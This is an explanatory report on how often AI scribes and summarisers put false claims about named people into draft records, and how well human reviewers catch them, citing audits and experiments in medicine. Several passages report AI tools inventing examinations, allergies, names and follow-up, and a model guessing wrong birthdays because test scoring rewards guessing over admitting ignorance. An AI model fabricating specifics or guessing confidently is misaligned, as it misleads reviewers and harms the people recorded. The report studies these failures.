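# Factual errors in AI-generated text about named people, and how well human review catches them

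## How AI tools write about a named person, and what the reviewer is asked to do

Doctors, social workers, teachers, police officers and asylum caseworkers keep written records about particular people, and AI tools now draft many of those records. Some tools summarise existing notes or files. Others, known as AI scribes, record and transcribe a conversation, then write a structured note from it. The result is a draft until a reviewer has read, corrected and approved it. The reviewer is a professional, usually the one who met the person the draft describes. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) cites an estimate that around a third of social workers use generative AI tools that can transcribe.

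The drafts sometimes contain statements that are specific, plausible and false. An invented example shows what this looks like. A school nurse meets the mother of a nine-year-old boy, Leo Marsh, with a scribe running on a laptop. Shortly afterwards the tool produces this:

> Leo Marsh, aged 9. Mother attended. Leo has missed fifty days of school this year because of asthma. He served a two-day exclusion last spring for fighting. He has had a hearing test. He sleeps badly. Review in June.

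The draft reads well, but the mother said fifteen days, and it was Leo's older brother who served the exclusion. The nurse only promised to arrange the hearing test. Nobody mentioned sleep. The draft also omits Leo's peanut allergy, which the mother did mention.

The fifty days, the exclusion and the hearing test are false specific claims, meaning untrue, concrete statements about a person (an event, diagnosis, remark, date or trait). The exclusion is also a wrong attribution, a fact about one person recorded as if it were about another. The line about sleep is a hallucination, a claim with no basis in the recording, notes or files the tool was given. The missing allergy is an omission, something important in the source that the draft leaves out. A similar error occurred in the simulated medication histories of *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, where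 a scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

Hallucination and falsity overlap, but they are different. Leo may sleep badly, in which case the tool invented a true sentence. And if the mother had miscounted the absences, a faithful draft would still contain a false claim. Reviewers can find what the tool made up by comparing a draft with the recording, but they can't find the speaker's own mistakes this way.

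### From the conversation to the draft

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes five steps from speech to patient record. A microphone captures the speech. Speech recognition turns it into a transcript with the speakers labelled. A large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word, writes a draft from the transcript. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text goes into the patient's record. A tool that works from written files skips the first two steps. Almost all the documented cases come from clinics. The steps would be much the same in Leo's school, but the error rates might differ.

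A claim can be wrong before it reaches the AI tool. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a 2026 study of simulated consultations, traced 20 interpreter errors through two AI scribes and found 11 in one product's notes and 12 in the other's. Of the ten errors in relaying the patient's words, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. A reviewer who relied on the same interpreter would have no reason to question these errors. The microphone also misses whatever people do not say aloud. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at one Californian health system. Several had begun saying aloud which arm a rash was on when the patient only pointed to it.

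Transcribing "fifteen" as "fifty" is an ordinary error. The usual measure of transcription errors is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. It weights every word equally, so a missing "not" counts the same as a missing "well", and a system with a low average error rate can still reverse a diagnosis. O'Kane and colleagues describe a test of orthodontic dictation in which one system turned an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. Systems also tend to drop or garble "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be the patient's only yes or no.

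Speech recognisers make stranger errors when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper, a widely used open speech recogniser from OpenAI, on audio that contained no speech. One current version produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0% of 600 clips of music and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. These figures are for Whisper alone, and running a speech detector first helps. The part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model steered by the audio. When the audio carries little evidence, the model produces sentences that are common in general, such as "thank you for watching". The problem is much rarer in recordings of people talking. Zolkepli cites an earlier test on more than 13,000 clips from an archive of speech by people with the language disorder aphasia, in which about 1% of transcripts contained invented phrases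 or sentences. These were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

Training a speech recogniser to output nothing when nobody is speaking can make it miss real speech. A Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, produced words for only 9.3% of the clips of miscellaneous sounds, but it recovered just 41.1% of the phrases people had actually spoken, against 69.8% for its parent model. Zolkepli then retrained Whisper on both silence and recordings of people saying the same stock phrases, which improved both scores, so the trade-off is not inevitable. It is still a reason to distrust a vendor who quotes only a hallucination rate.

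The software must also assign each sentence in the transcript to a speaker, and it can make mistakes when a third person is in the room. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues about a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss another patient's chemotherapy order, and the order appeared in the notes of the patient in the room.

Summarising adds a different kind of risk, because the language model has to select and rephrase. Parker warns that errors at this stage may be harder to see than errors in a transcript, and may matter more. The risk comes partly from how language models learn. They pick up patterns, which works for spelling but fails for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there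 only once, a model that has had only that training should be expected to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most of the tests that developers optimise for give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess scores better on average. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

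A scribe has a transcript to work from and need not recall anybody's birthday, so that proof does not apply to it directly. What seems to carry over is the behaviour at a gap. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, from 2025, comes close to a controlled demonstration. OpenAI's GPT-4 summarised hospital notes in which a de-identification process had blanked out some passages. Reviewers found 15 cases in which the summary filled in a blank, one of them with the word "headache". In 11 more it supplied details of specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, who ran three commercial scribes on the same consultations, report a patient whose name was inaudible on the recording. The note called the patient "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy. (A scribe connected to the patient's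 file would not have needed to find a name, as they point out.)

Leo's hearing test illustrates another type of summary error, in which the note includes something discussed in the conversation but misstates whether it happened or how certain it was. Fox and colleagues found a heart tracing recorded as performed that day, although the patient still had to book it with reception. They also found a thumb splint recorded as applied, although the clinician had proposed it and immediately withdrawn it in favour of a wrist brace. Clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues complained that when they said "possibly", the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

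Checking whether each claim in a summary is true or false will miss some faults. Parker describes an experiment by Sam Rickman in which Google's Gemma model summarised identical care notes under a man's name and a woman's. The summaries described Mr Jones as "unable to access the community" and Mrs Jones as managing her daily activities despite her difficulties. A reviewer who saw only one summary would have little reason to object to it.

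### What the reviewer can check the draft against

Anyone can look up a politician's birthplace if a chatbot gets it wrong, but no encyclopaedia has an entry on Leo Marsh. The nurse can compare the draft with a memory of the meeting, any handwritten notes, and the recording if it still exists, which it often will not. Products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects the family's privacy but destroys the best evidence against a false claim. Handwritten notes are likely to be thin, since a scribe is meant to spare people from taking them.

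Reviewers' memory helps them catch some errors more than others. The nurse will probably notice the exclusion but may well miss the fifty days. Some invented details are too ordinary to stand out. For example, Fox and colleagues quote a patient whose pain "started yesterday" and a note that dated it to mid-morning on 9 August 2026. They expect reviewers to miss such details, though they did not test this. The missing peanut allergy is even harder to notice because the reviewer has to recall it without a prompt from the page, which is why O'Kane and colleagues single out omissions as difficult to catch.

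### Why careful people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to look less hard for evidence against it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, traces the idea to research on aviation and reviews the experiments on doctors. In the clearest of them, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary practice, because real products err far less often than the simulated one did.

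Training may not solve the problem. In a trial that Sánchez also covers, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those given advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The closest parallel for omissions is a small eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI failed to flag was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. Some apparent automation bias may be deference to advice in general, since in one experiment wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought a human expert had given it.

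People check an AI tool's work less after it has repeatedly done well. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described checking the system's work at first and then letting it run once it seemed good. They then had 36 people supervise a coding agent. Participants readily identified faults when the code failed visibly, but they often missed silent faults in code that passed the available checks, and stayed highly confident. The experiment covered only programming, but a false sentence about Leo is also a silent fault, because it is grammatical and nothing on the screen marks it as wrong.

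People who search images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the original finding that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the target's frequency dropped from 50% of images to 1%. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, searchers can still see targets as well as before, but they demand more evidence before they call something a target and, on a leading account, also give up sooner. These findings may not apply directly to someone who reviews many error-free reports, because the experiments used pictures rather than prose. In several of them, the effect also weakened or vanished when nobody told the searchers whether they had been right, and reviewers of drafts seldom hear what they missed.

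Many drafts do not get a full reading. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who regularly used AI for documents said they checked, on average, 70% of its output line by line, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. The survey covers one hospital and relies on self-reports, so the true share could easily be lower.

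### The arithmetic of review

How many errors survive depends on two quantities. The error rate is the share of drafts that contain an error. The detection rate is the share of those errors that reviewers find and correct. Together they give the residual error rate, the share of approved documents that still contain an error:

residual error rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

If a school produces 240 reports with an AI tool and 5% of the drafts contain one false claim each, 12 drafts need correcting. A reviewer who catches a third of the false claims leaves 8 reports with an error (3.3%), while one who catches 90% leaves about 1 (0.5%). These figures are invented. Later sections give measured ones from an audit of scribes and an experiment with doctors.

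*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search. If a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/5). On that assumption, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each report would catch about a third of the errors, and catching 90% would take eleven and a half minutes per report. For 240 reports, that is 8 hours of work to catch a third of the errors and 46 hours to catch 90%. Getting from 90% to 99% would take another 46 hours.

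The two quantities also affect each other. If the tool improves, so that 2% of drafts contain a false claim instead of 5%, and reviewers relax, so that they catch 75% instead of 90%, the residual error rate is still 0.5%. Lijo generalizes this result to a worker who weighs checking time against the harm of a missed error. In this model, a better tool makes the work faster but doesn't change the residual error rate, until the tool is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. The model also predicts that a worker who overrates the tool will finish sooner and miss more errors. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer. When told that the drafts were ten times more accurate than they were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The model has not been tested on human reviewers.

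*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the volume of drafts matters too, because reviewers catch a smaller share of errors once proper review would take more time than they have. It also points out that an institution sees only the errors its reviewers catch. In the example, the reviewer who catches a third of the false claims makes 4 corrections, but so would a perfect reviewer of much better drafts that contained only 4 false claims in total. The head teacher cannot tell from the number of corrections which case applies.

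Institutions have three main controls. Per-item review requires a human to check every draft, not just a sample, but doesn't guarantee how many errors the reviewer will catch. A confidence indicator is a mark, colour, number or phrase showing how likely a passage is to be correct. It is meant to raise the detection rate by directing the reviewer's few minutes to doubtful passages, but it could backfire if a false sentence is unmarked. Accept-or-reject feedback is a record of whether reviewers kept, changed or discarded a draft. The people running the tool can use this record to monitor it or to lower the error rate of later drafts. However, the feedback records missed errors as accepted text, including the 8 false claims the reviewer missed in the calculation above.

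### After approval

Storing the record adds a few errors, such as text pasted into the wrong person's file, but the larger change is in how people read it. Once approved, the text has a professional's name on it, and later readers take it as the account of someone who was there. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues audited added physical examinations to the notes of telephone consultations, in the part of the note that the next doctor treats as observed fact. In another consultation, about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

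Staff already copy and paste between electronic records, and some scribes draw on the existing file when they write a new draft, so a false claim that one reviewer approved can be repeated in later notes. O'Kane and colleagues add that longer notes may push hospitals towards AI summaries of whole files, where details can change again. When Leo's review takes place in June, the nurse's note will be part of his file. Nobody will have arranged the hearing test, because the file lists it as done, and a new teacher will read about an exclusion that he never served.

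## Three medical scribes tested on the same consultations

Most attempts to measure how often AI-generated text contains errors come from medicine. The most detailed is the August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues, the source of several examples above. They put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C, and searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. Their checks confirmed at least one error in 177 notes, or 31.3%. When they varied the checks on a sample of the same notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on which AI model judged the errors and how strict its instructions were.

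### How the audit counted errors

None of the consultations involved a real patient. In 57 of them, clinicians saw actors in simulated UK primary care appointments, and another 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40 and put details that scribes tend to mishandle into 30 of these. Scribes B and C worked from replayed audio, while Scribe A worked from a transcript. Scribe A also produced two notes per consultation, using different templates, so the total exceeds three notes per consultation.

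AI models did most of the searching and judging. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. This produced 13,678 candidate errors, which were cut to 5,898 using the model's own ratings of importance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked each remaining candidate against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute any they reasonably could. Both rejected 4,663 candidates and both kept 423. A third model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the 812 on which they disagreed and upheld 195, bringing the total to 618 verified findings.

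Different passes often reported the same mistake. The team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors, though a simpler matching method gave between 352 and 529. Double counting does not affect the 31.3% figure, because each note counts once no matter how many findings it has.

Two clinicians then judged samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had verified. A doctor who was also an author accepted 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician with no other role in the study accepted 12 of 12. However, they also accepted all 13 candidates in the samples that the models had rated as important but rejected. The models may have rejected many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a supposed error. The samples contained no deliberately false candidates, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

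### What the scribes got wrong

The largest group of findings, 111 from 33 consultations, concerned allergies and medicines, and all three scribes contributed to it. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave the dose as 500 mg, half the intended amount. Ibuprofen, which a patient took for period pain, became nifedipine, a drug for high blood pressure. A skin cream called Cetraben became cetirizine, an oral antihistamine. These names sound somewhat alike, so the speech recogniser may have misheard them. Other notes left out information. In one consultation, the patient answered the allergy question and the doctor then prescribed a drug, but the note omitted the answer.

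Another 93 findings, from 34 consultations, were invented identities. The scribes supplied names that were inaudible on the recording and sexes that nobody had stated. A patient who gave his name as John Smith was described as "a 32-year-old woman". A further 44 findings were calendar dates that a scribe substituted for words like "yesterday".

A scribe connected to the patient's file would know the name, the sex and the date of the appointment, so counting these two groups of errors may overstate the problem. Excluding them lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. This removes only 37 of the 177 faulty notes, because the rest also had other errors. The rate for connected scribes could differ from 24.8%, since a file might prevent other errors too, and the audit could not test what a scribe does when the file and the conversation disagree.

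Scribes B and C added physical examinations to the notes of telephone calls, which accounted for 42 findings from ten consultations. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included an examination section describing the rash. In a similar case, the note listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the clinic's own measurements, and recorded it as 13.7°C instead of 37°C.

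All three scribes recorded plans or options as things that had happened, like Leo's hearing test. There were 46 findings of this kind, including the heart tracing that a patient still had to book. In another case, a doctor and patient discussed choosing between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescriptions.

Unlike the other two scribes, Scribe A often left out the diagnosis. In one consultation, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. There were 53 such omissions across both of Scribe A's templates, so the cause is probably the way the product structures its notes.

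The models graded 476 of 617 findings (77%) as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. Earlier stages had already removed most of the minor errors, so this percentage does not apply to all scribe errors.

Errors appeared in 21.3% of Scribe A's notes, 40.4% of Scribe B's and 42.3% of Scribe C's. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because Scribe A worked from a transcript and did not have to recognise speech. The rate also varied by type of consultation. It was 43.4% for the UK recordings and 13.5% for the ten scripts that an author wrote without planting any traps, so a different mix of consultations would have changed the overall error rate.

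### How the standard changes the count

The two checking models were given a deliberately strict instruction. They had to reject a candidate if it could pass as a paraphrase, a justified clinical inference or a normal habit of note-writing, if it was clinically unimportant, or if they were unsure. To test the effect of this strictness, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes again under a lenient instruction. It told the model to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The evidence and settings stayed the same.

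| Who judged, and how strictly | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models plus the tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient reviewer kept all 134 candidates that the strict panel had verified in this sample and added 889 more. Much of the gap therefore comes from what counts as an error worth reporting. The clearest case is text under the wrong heading, where the strict panel verified 4.3% of candidates and the lenient reviewer 88.5%. Even with the same strict instruction, using GPT-5.5 alone instead of Claude Opus 5 alone doubled the share of faulty notes.

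No outside standard shows which figure is right. The lenient instruction is closer to what a reviewer is supposed to do before signing. The strict one is better for counting false specific claims, because it favours errors that a judge can settle by looking at the text. The strict panel verified 32.2% of candidate dose errors and 24.6% of candidate fabrications, but only 6.1% of candidate omissions and 4.5% of plans written up as done. The 31.3% is therefore a cautious count of notes with a clear and fairly important error, and it badly understates how many notes a careful reviewer would want to change.

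This difference affects the review calculation, which was based on one error per faulty draft. Under the lenient instruction, the notes averaged 8.9 findings, some of them duplicates. Suppose a note contains nine errors and the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one. The chance that the reviewer misses at least one is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

Error counts in other studies also depend on how errors are judged. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a stricter rule for borderline cases would have cut the number of interpreter errors that reached the notes from 11 to 9 for one scribe and from 12 to 11 for the other. Fox and colleagues also cite two studies by companies that sell scribes. In one, the share of notes with a problem fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as unsupported. In the other, an automated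 reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without its help flagged them in 6.2%. Either the automated reviewer flagged too many notes or the clinicians missed many errors.

NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues found no official standard for calculating it. A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's error rate without also asking how it was measured.

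### What the audit could not measure

The audit used acted consultations, which are shorter and less messy than real ones, and covered only English-language primary care and outpatient visits. Fox and colleagues also did not ask any doctor to review and sign a note at normal speed, so the 31.3% is an error rate for drafts. The rate after review could be much lower or only slightly lower.

The count includes only errors that at least one of the twelve passes proposed, and nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that Claude Opus 5 discarded as unimportant. Omissions are probably the most undercounted, because AI checkers are poor at noticing what is missing.

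The lead author works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and so has a commercial interest in the paper's advice that buyers demand better evaluations, although the audit used none of Composo's products. The team has published its prompts, its code and all 618 findings with the supporting transcript passages, so other researchers can repeat the method. They cannot recheck the results for each product, because the team has withheld the scribes' names and the text of their notes.

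### Why other audits give different numbers

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, found errors in a much larger share of notes. They turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a junior doctor read the doctor's, with one of two commercial scribes running. The junior doctors then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them (70%). They had just read the conversation aloud, used their own sense of what a note should contain, and had not been told to dismiss doubtful cases. Comparing 70% with 31.3% therefore does not show that these earlier scribes were twice as bad.

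The two audits also differ on which errors are most common. Omissions made up 83% and 54% of the errors for the two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested, against 23.1% of the findings in the 2026 audit. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) ran seven commercial scribes on eight acted UK consultations and also found that most errors (83.8%) were omissions. The strict panel explains at least part of the difference. When Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 of the omissions that the panel had rejected, ten of the supposedly missing facts turned out to be recorded elsewhere in the same note. A human reviewer might well count an allergy as missing if it is not in the allergy section.

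The studies' results are closer when compared by the share of notes with errors instead of the number of errors. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, and doctors who rated their own AI drafts in another study reported omissions in 18% of them.

Omissions are more common than hallucinations in most audits, but each hallucination is more likely to be serious. Four doctors rated the severity of every error that Draper and colleagues found. They judged 18.8% of hallucinations to be very relevant to the patient's care or worse, compared with 5.3% of omissions. The hallucinations included a non-smoker recorded as a pipe smoker. Omissions still accounted for 60% of the severe errors because there were so many of them. A reviewer who looks only for false statements will therefore miss most of the severe errors.

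The type of consultation made a large difference here too. The typical note had no errors when the consultation was about headaches and five when it was about a rash. The doctor in the headache consultation gave a clear diagnosis and plan, while the rash remained unexplained and needed further tests. Two scenarios are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one holds elsewhere, scribes do worst on the cases where the next doctor most needs an accurate note.

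Some of the lowest published error rates are low because they count sentences rather than notes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, also affiliated with a vendor, in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of those sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The 1.47% can't be compared directly with one note in three, because a note contains many sentences. If each sentence in a 20-sentence note had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 26% of notes would contain at least one. In practice errors tend to cluster in the same notes, which would lower the figure.

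### How doctors' own notes compare

Doctors also make mistakes in their notes, but the audits described so far had no human-written notes for comparison. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) included them in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, which used recordings of 97 real outpatient visits from Suki, a company that sells an AI scribe. Suki's software wrote one note for each visit, and a specialist who had not been there wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians then rated both notes without knowing which was which. They reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

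The 20% is surprisingly high for specialists who could consult the recording. This may be because raters answered only yes or no to whether any inaccuracies were due to hallucinated content, so they could have answered yes for a physician's reasonable inference or a simple slip. The same ambiguity would have inflated the figure for the AI notes, so the gap of 11 percentage points is more informative than either number alone. That gap is based on one scribe and five physician authors, one per specialty. All the study's authors list an affiliation with Suki, although the company would not have wanted a result that favours physicians.

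The raters preferred the AI note to the physician's by 47% to 39%. They found the AI notes more thorough and better organised, but less accurate and less concise. A reviewer who judges notes by how complete and tidy they look could easily approve the note with more false claims.

A larger comparison favoured humans more clearly. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues for the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former US soldiers. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher for all five visits. The gap was especially large for a patient with acute low back pain. The Hospitalist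 reports that clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 for that visit and the scribes 20.3. Some recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two featured accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks.

These scores measure overall quality, including organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy, so they can't be converted into an error rate. The scale is also unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Small differences therefore mean little, although a gap of more than 23 points is hard to dismiss.

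In both of these studies, the people writing the notes worked from recordings, with no patient present and no others waiting. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) compared AI notes with those doctors wrote during normal clinics, using 18 pairs of notes from five outpatient clinics at an Australian hospital where a scribe ran silently. This time the AI notes scored higher overall, at 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6, though the doctors' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy, at 4.83 out of 5 against 4.67. With 18 pairs and a single rater, who belonged to the project team, the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that busy doctors leave things out and that a scribe's advantage is thoroughness. When the hospital later surveyed clinicians who had used the scribe, 47% of the 43 who replied said they had seen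 it hallucinate.

Human notes were more accurate in all three comparisons, by a little in two and by more in the third. None of the comparisons shows that doctors' own notes are free of error. An AI draft could end up better than what the doctor would have written alone, but only if the doctor finds the false claims and corrects them properly.

### How Ontario bought scribes that had failed its tests

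The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the province tested scribes before recommending them to doctors, and approved 20 vendors whose notes all contained errors. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Twelve of the 20 approved scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented details, including blood tests nobody had mentioned and a statement that there were "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

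These figures are shares of products, not of notes, so the 12 in 20 does not mean that 60% of notes named the wrong drug. The tests may also have overstated the products' accuracy, because vendors processed the recordings themselves and submitted the results. Vendors had to declare that the notes were unedited, but the Auditor General of Ontario points out that they could have processed a recording several times, and nobody watched a live demonstration.

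The errors had little effect on which vendors won approval. Note accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 available points, or about 4%. A vendor's presence in Ontario, such as local partnerships and the location of its headquarters, was worth 159 points, or 30%. Approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Vendors needed 371 points overall but had no minimum score for accuracy, so one could have scored zero for accuracy, lost another 139 points elsewhere and still qualified.

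Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy more weight. It argued that scoring was only part of the process because vendors first had to meet mandatory criteria. At that stage, vendors only declared that their own products complied. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future purchases of AI systems.

The exact numbers may be out of date. Participants in a discussion summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, noted that the tools are changing quickly and that the findings apply to products in use up to the summer of 2025. But the 2026 audit found wrong drugs and invented details in three products about a year later, so newer software had not eliminated these kinds of error.

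The remaining safeguard in Ontario was review by doctors. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to check each note, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended making confirmation compulsory, and Supply Ontario agreed to explore with vendors whether future contracts could include this requirement. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for government procurement, told reporters that humans were still involved (CP24, 2026). Ontario's tests had assessed what the scribes wrote, but not how many of the wrong drugs and invented findings a doctor would have caught.

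## Twenty doctors and four drafts that contained errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues, whose scribe test found errors in 70% of notes, also measured how many errors doctors catch. In an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025, they gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and on average the doctors missed about two thirds of them.

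### What the doctors sent

The doctors came from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each worked through 18 messages like those patients send through an online portal, editing the AI's reply to each one before "sending" it. Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describe the four faulty drafts. One had a typo in a medicine's name. Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third understated how urgently a patient with signs of a possible blood clot needed help. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill without urgent treatment.

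PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* counts an error as caught if the doctor's edits had removed it by the time they "sent" the reply. This rule gives no credit for anything a doctor noticed or planned but did not write down, such as telephoning the child's parents.

Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts. On average, the doctors caught about a third of the errors, the same rate as the weaker reviewer in the school example above.

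According to Medical Economics, 35% to 45% of the doctors, or seven to nine per draft, sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since 13 to 15 doctors missed each error, four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked the facts.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy, 75% thought them safe to use and 70% thought them accurate. Only one doctor had caught every error, so at least 17 of the 18 doctors who called the drafts trustworthy had just "sent" a patient a faulty reply. Their opinion is understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound and a doctor who misses an error has no reason to think less of the tool. A hospital therefore can't use satisfaction surveys to find out whether review is working.

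### Would doctors do better with real patients?

Five of the twenty doctors (25%) caught the ketoacidosis error. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 47%. Recruiting more doctors would narrow it, but the experiment would still include only four errors, and a different four might have been much easier or harder to spot.

All four errors differ somewhat from the false claim that Leo Marsh served an exclusion. A doctor could find them with a careful reading of the patient's message and some medical knowledge, but Leo's nurse has to remember what his mother said, which is easier for some claims than for others. The miss rate could therefore be higher or lower than two-thirds for specific false claims about a person the reviewer has met.

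The patients were invented, which probably made the doctors' task harder. A family doctor who knew that a child had diabetes would be more likely to think of ketoacidosis, and one who had prescribed a medicine would be more likely to notice that its name was misspelt. The task was probably easier in other ways, because the participants were taking part in a study of their own editing and had 18 messages to answer. Primary care doctors receive almost 50 a day on top of their appointments, according to Biro and Ratwani.

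Errors may also have been unusually common in the experiment, appearing in 22% of the drafts. In a 2024 study by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, six cancer doctors judged that 7.1% of GPT-4's replies to invented patients could put the patient at risk if nobody edited them. If dangerous errors are only a third as common in practice as in the experiment, the research on rare targets suggests that doctors would miss a larger share of them. The dangerous replies in the Boston study usually failed to tell the patient to seek care immediately, so the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts were at least realistic.

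A broader definition of error gives a much higher rate. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports 0.69 errors per draft, but its error categories include lack of empathy and excessive brevity.

The experiment also had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies. Some of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis might have missed it without a draft too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Suppose an AI tool and a doctor working alone would each mishandle 10% of messages. If their failures are independent, both go wrong on only 1% of messages. If they fail on the same messages, both go wrong on 10%, and review achieves nothing. For example, a doctor who has not heard that vaccination advice has changed cannot correct a draft that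 repeats the old advice.

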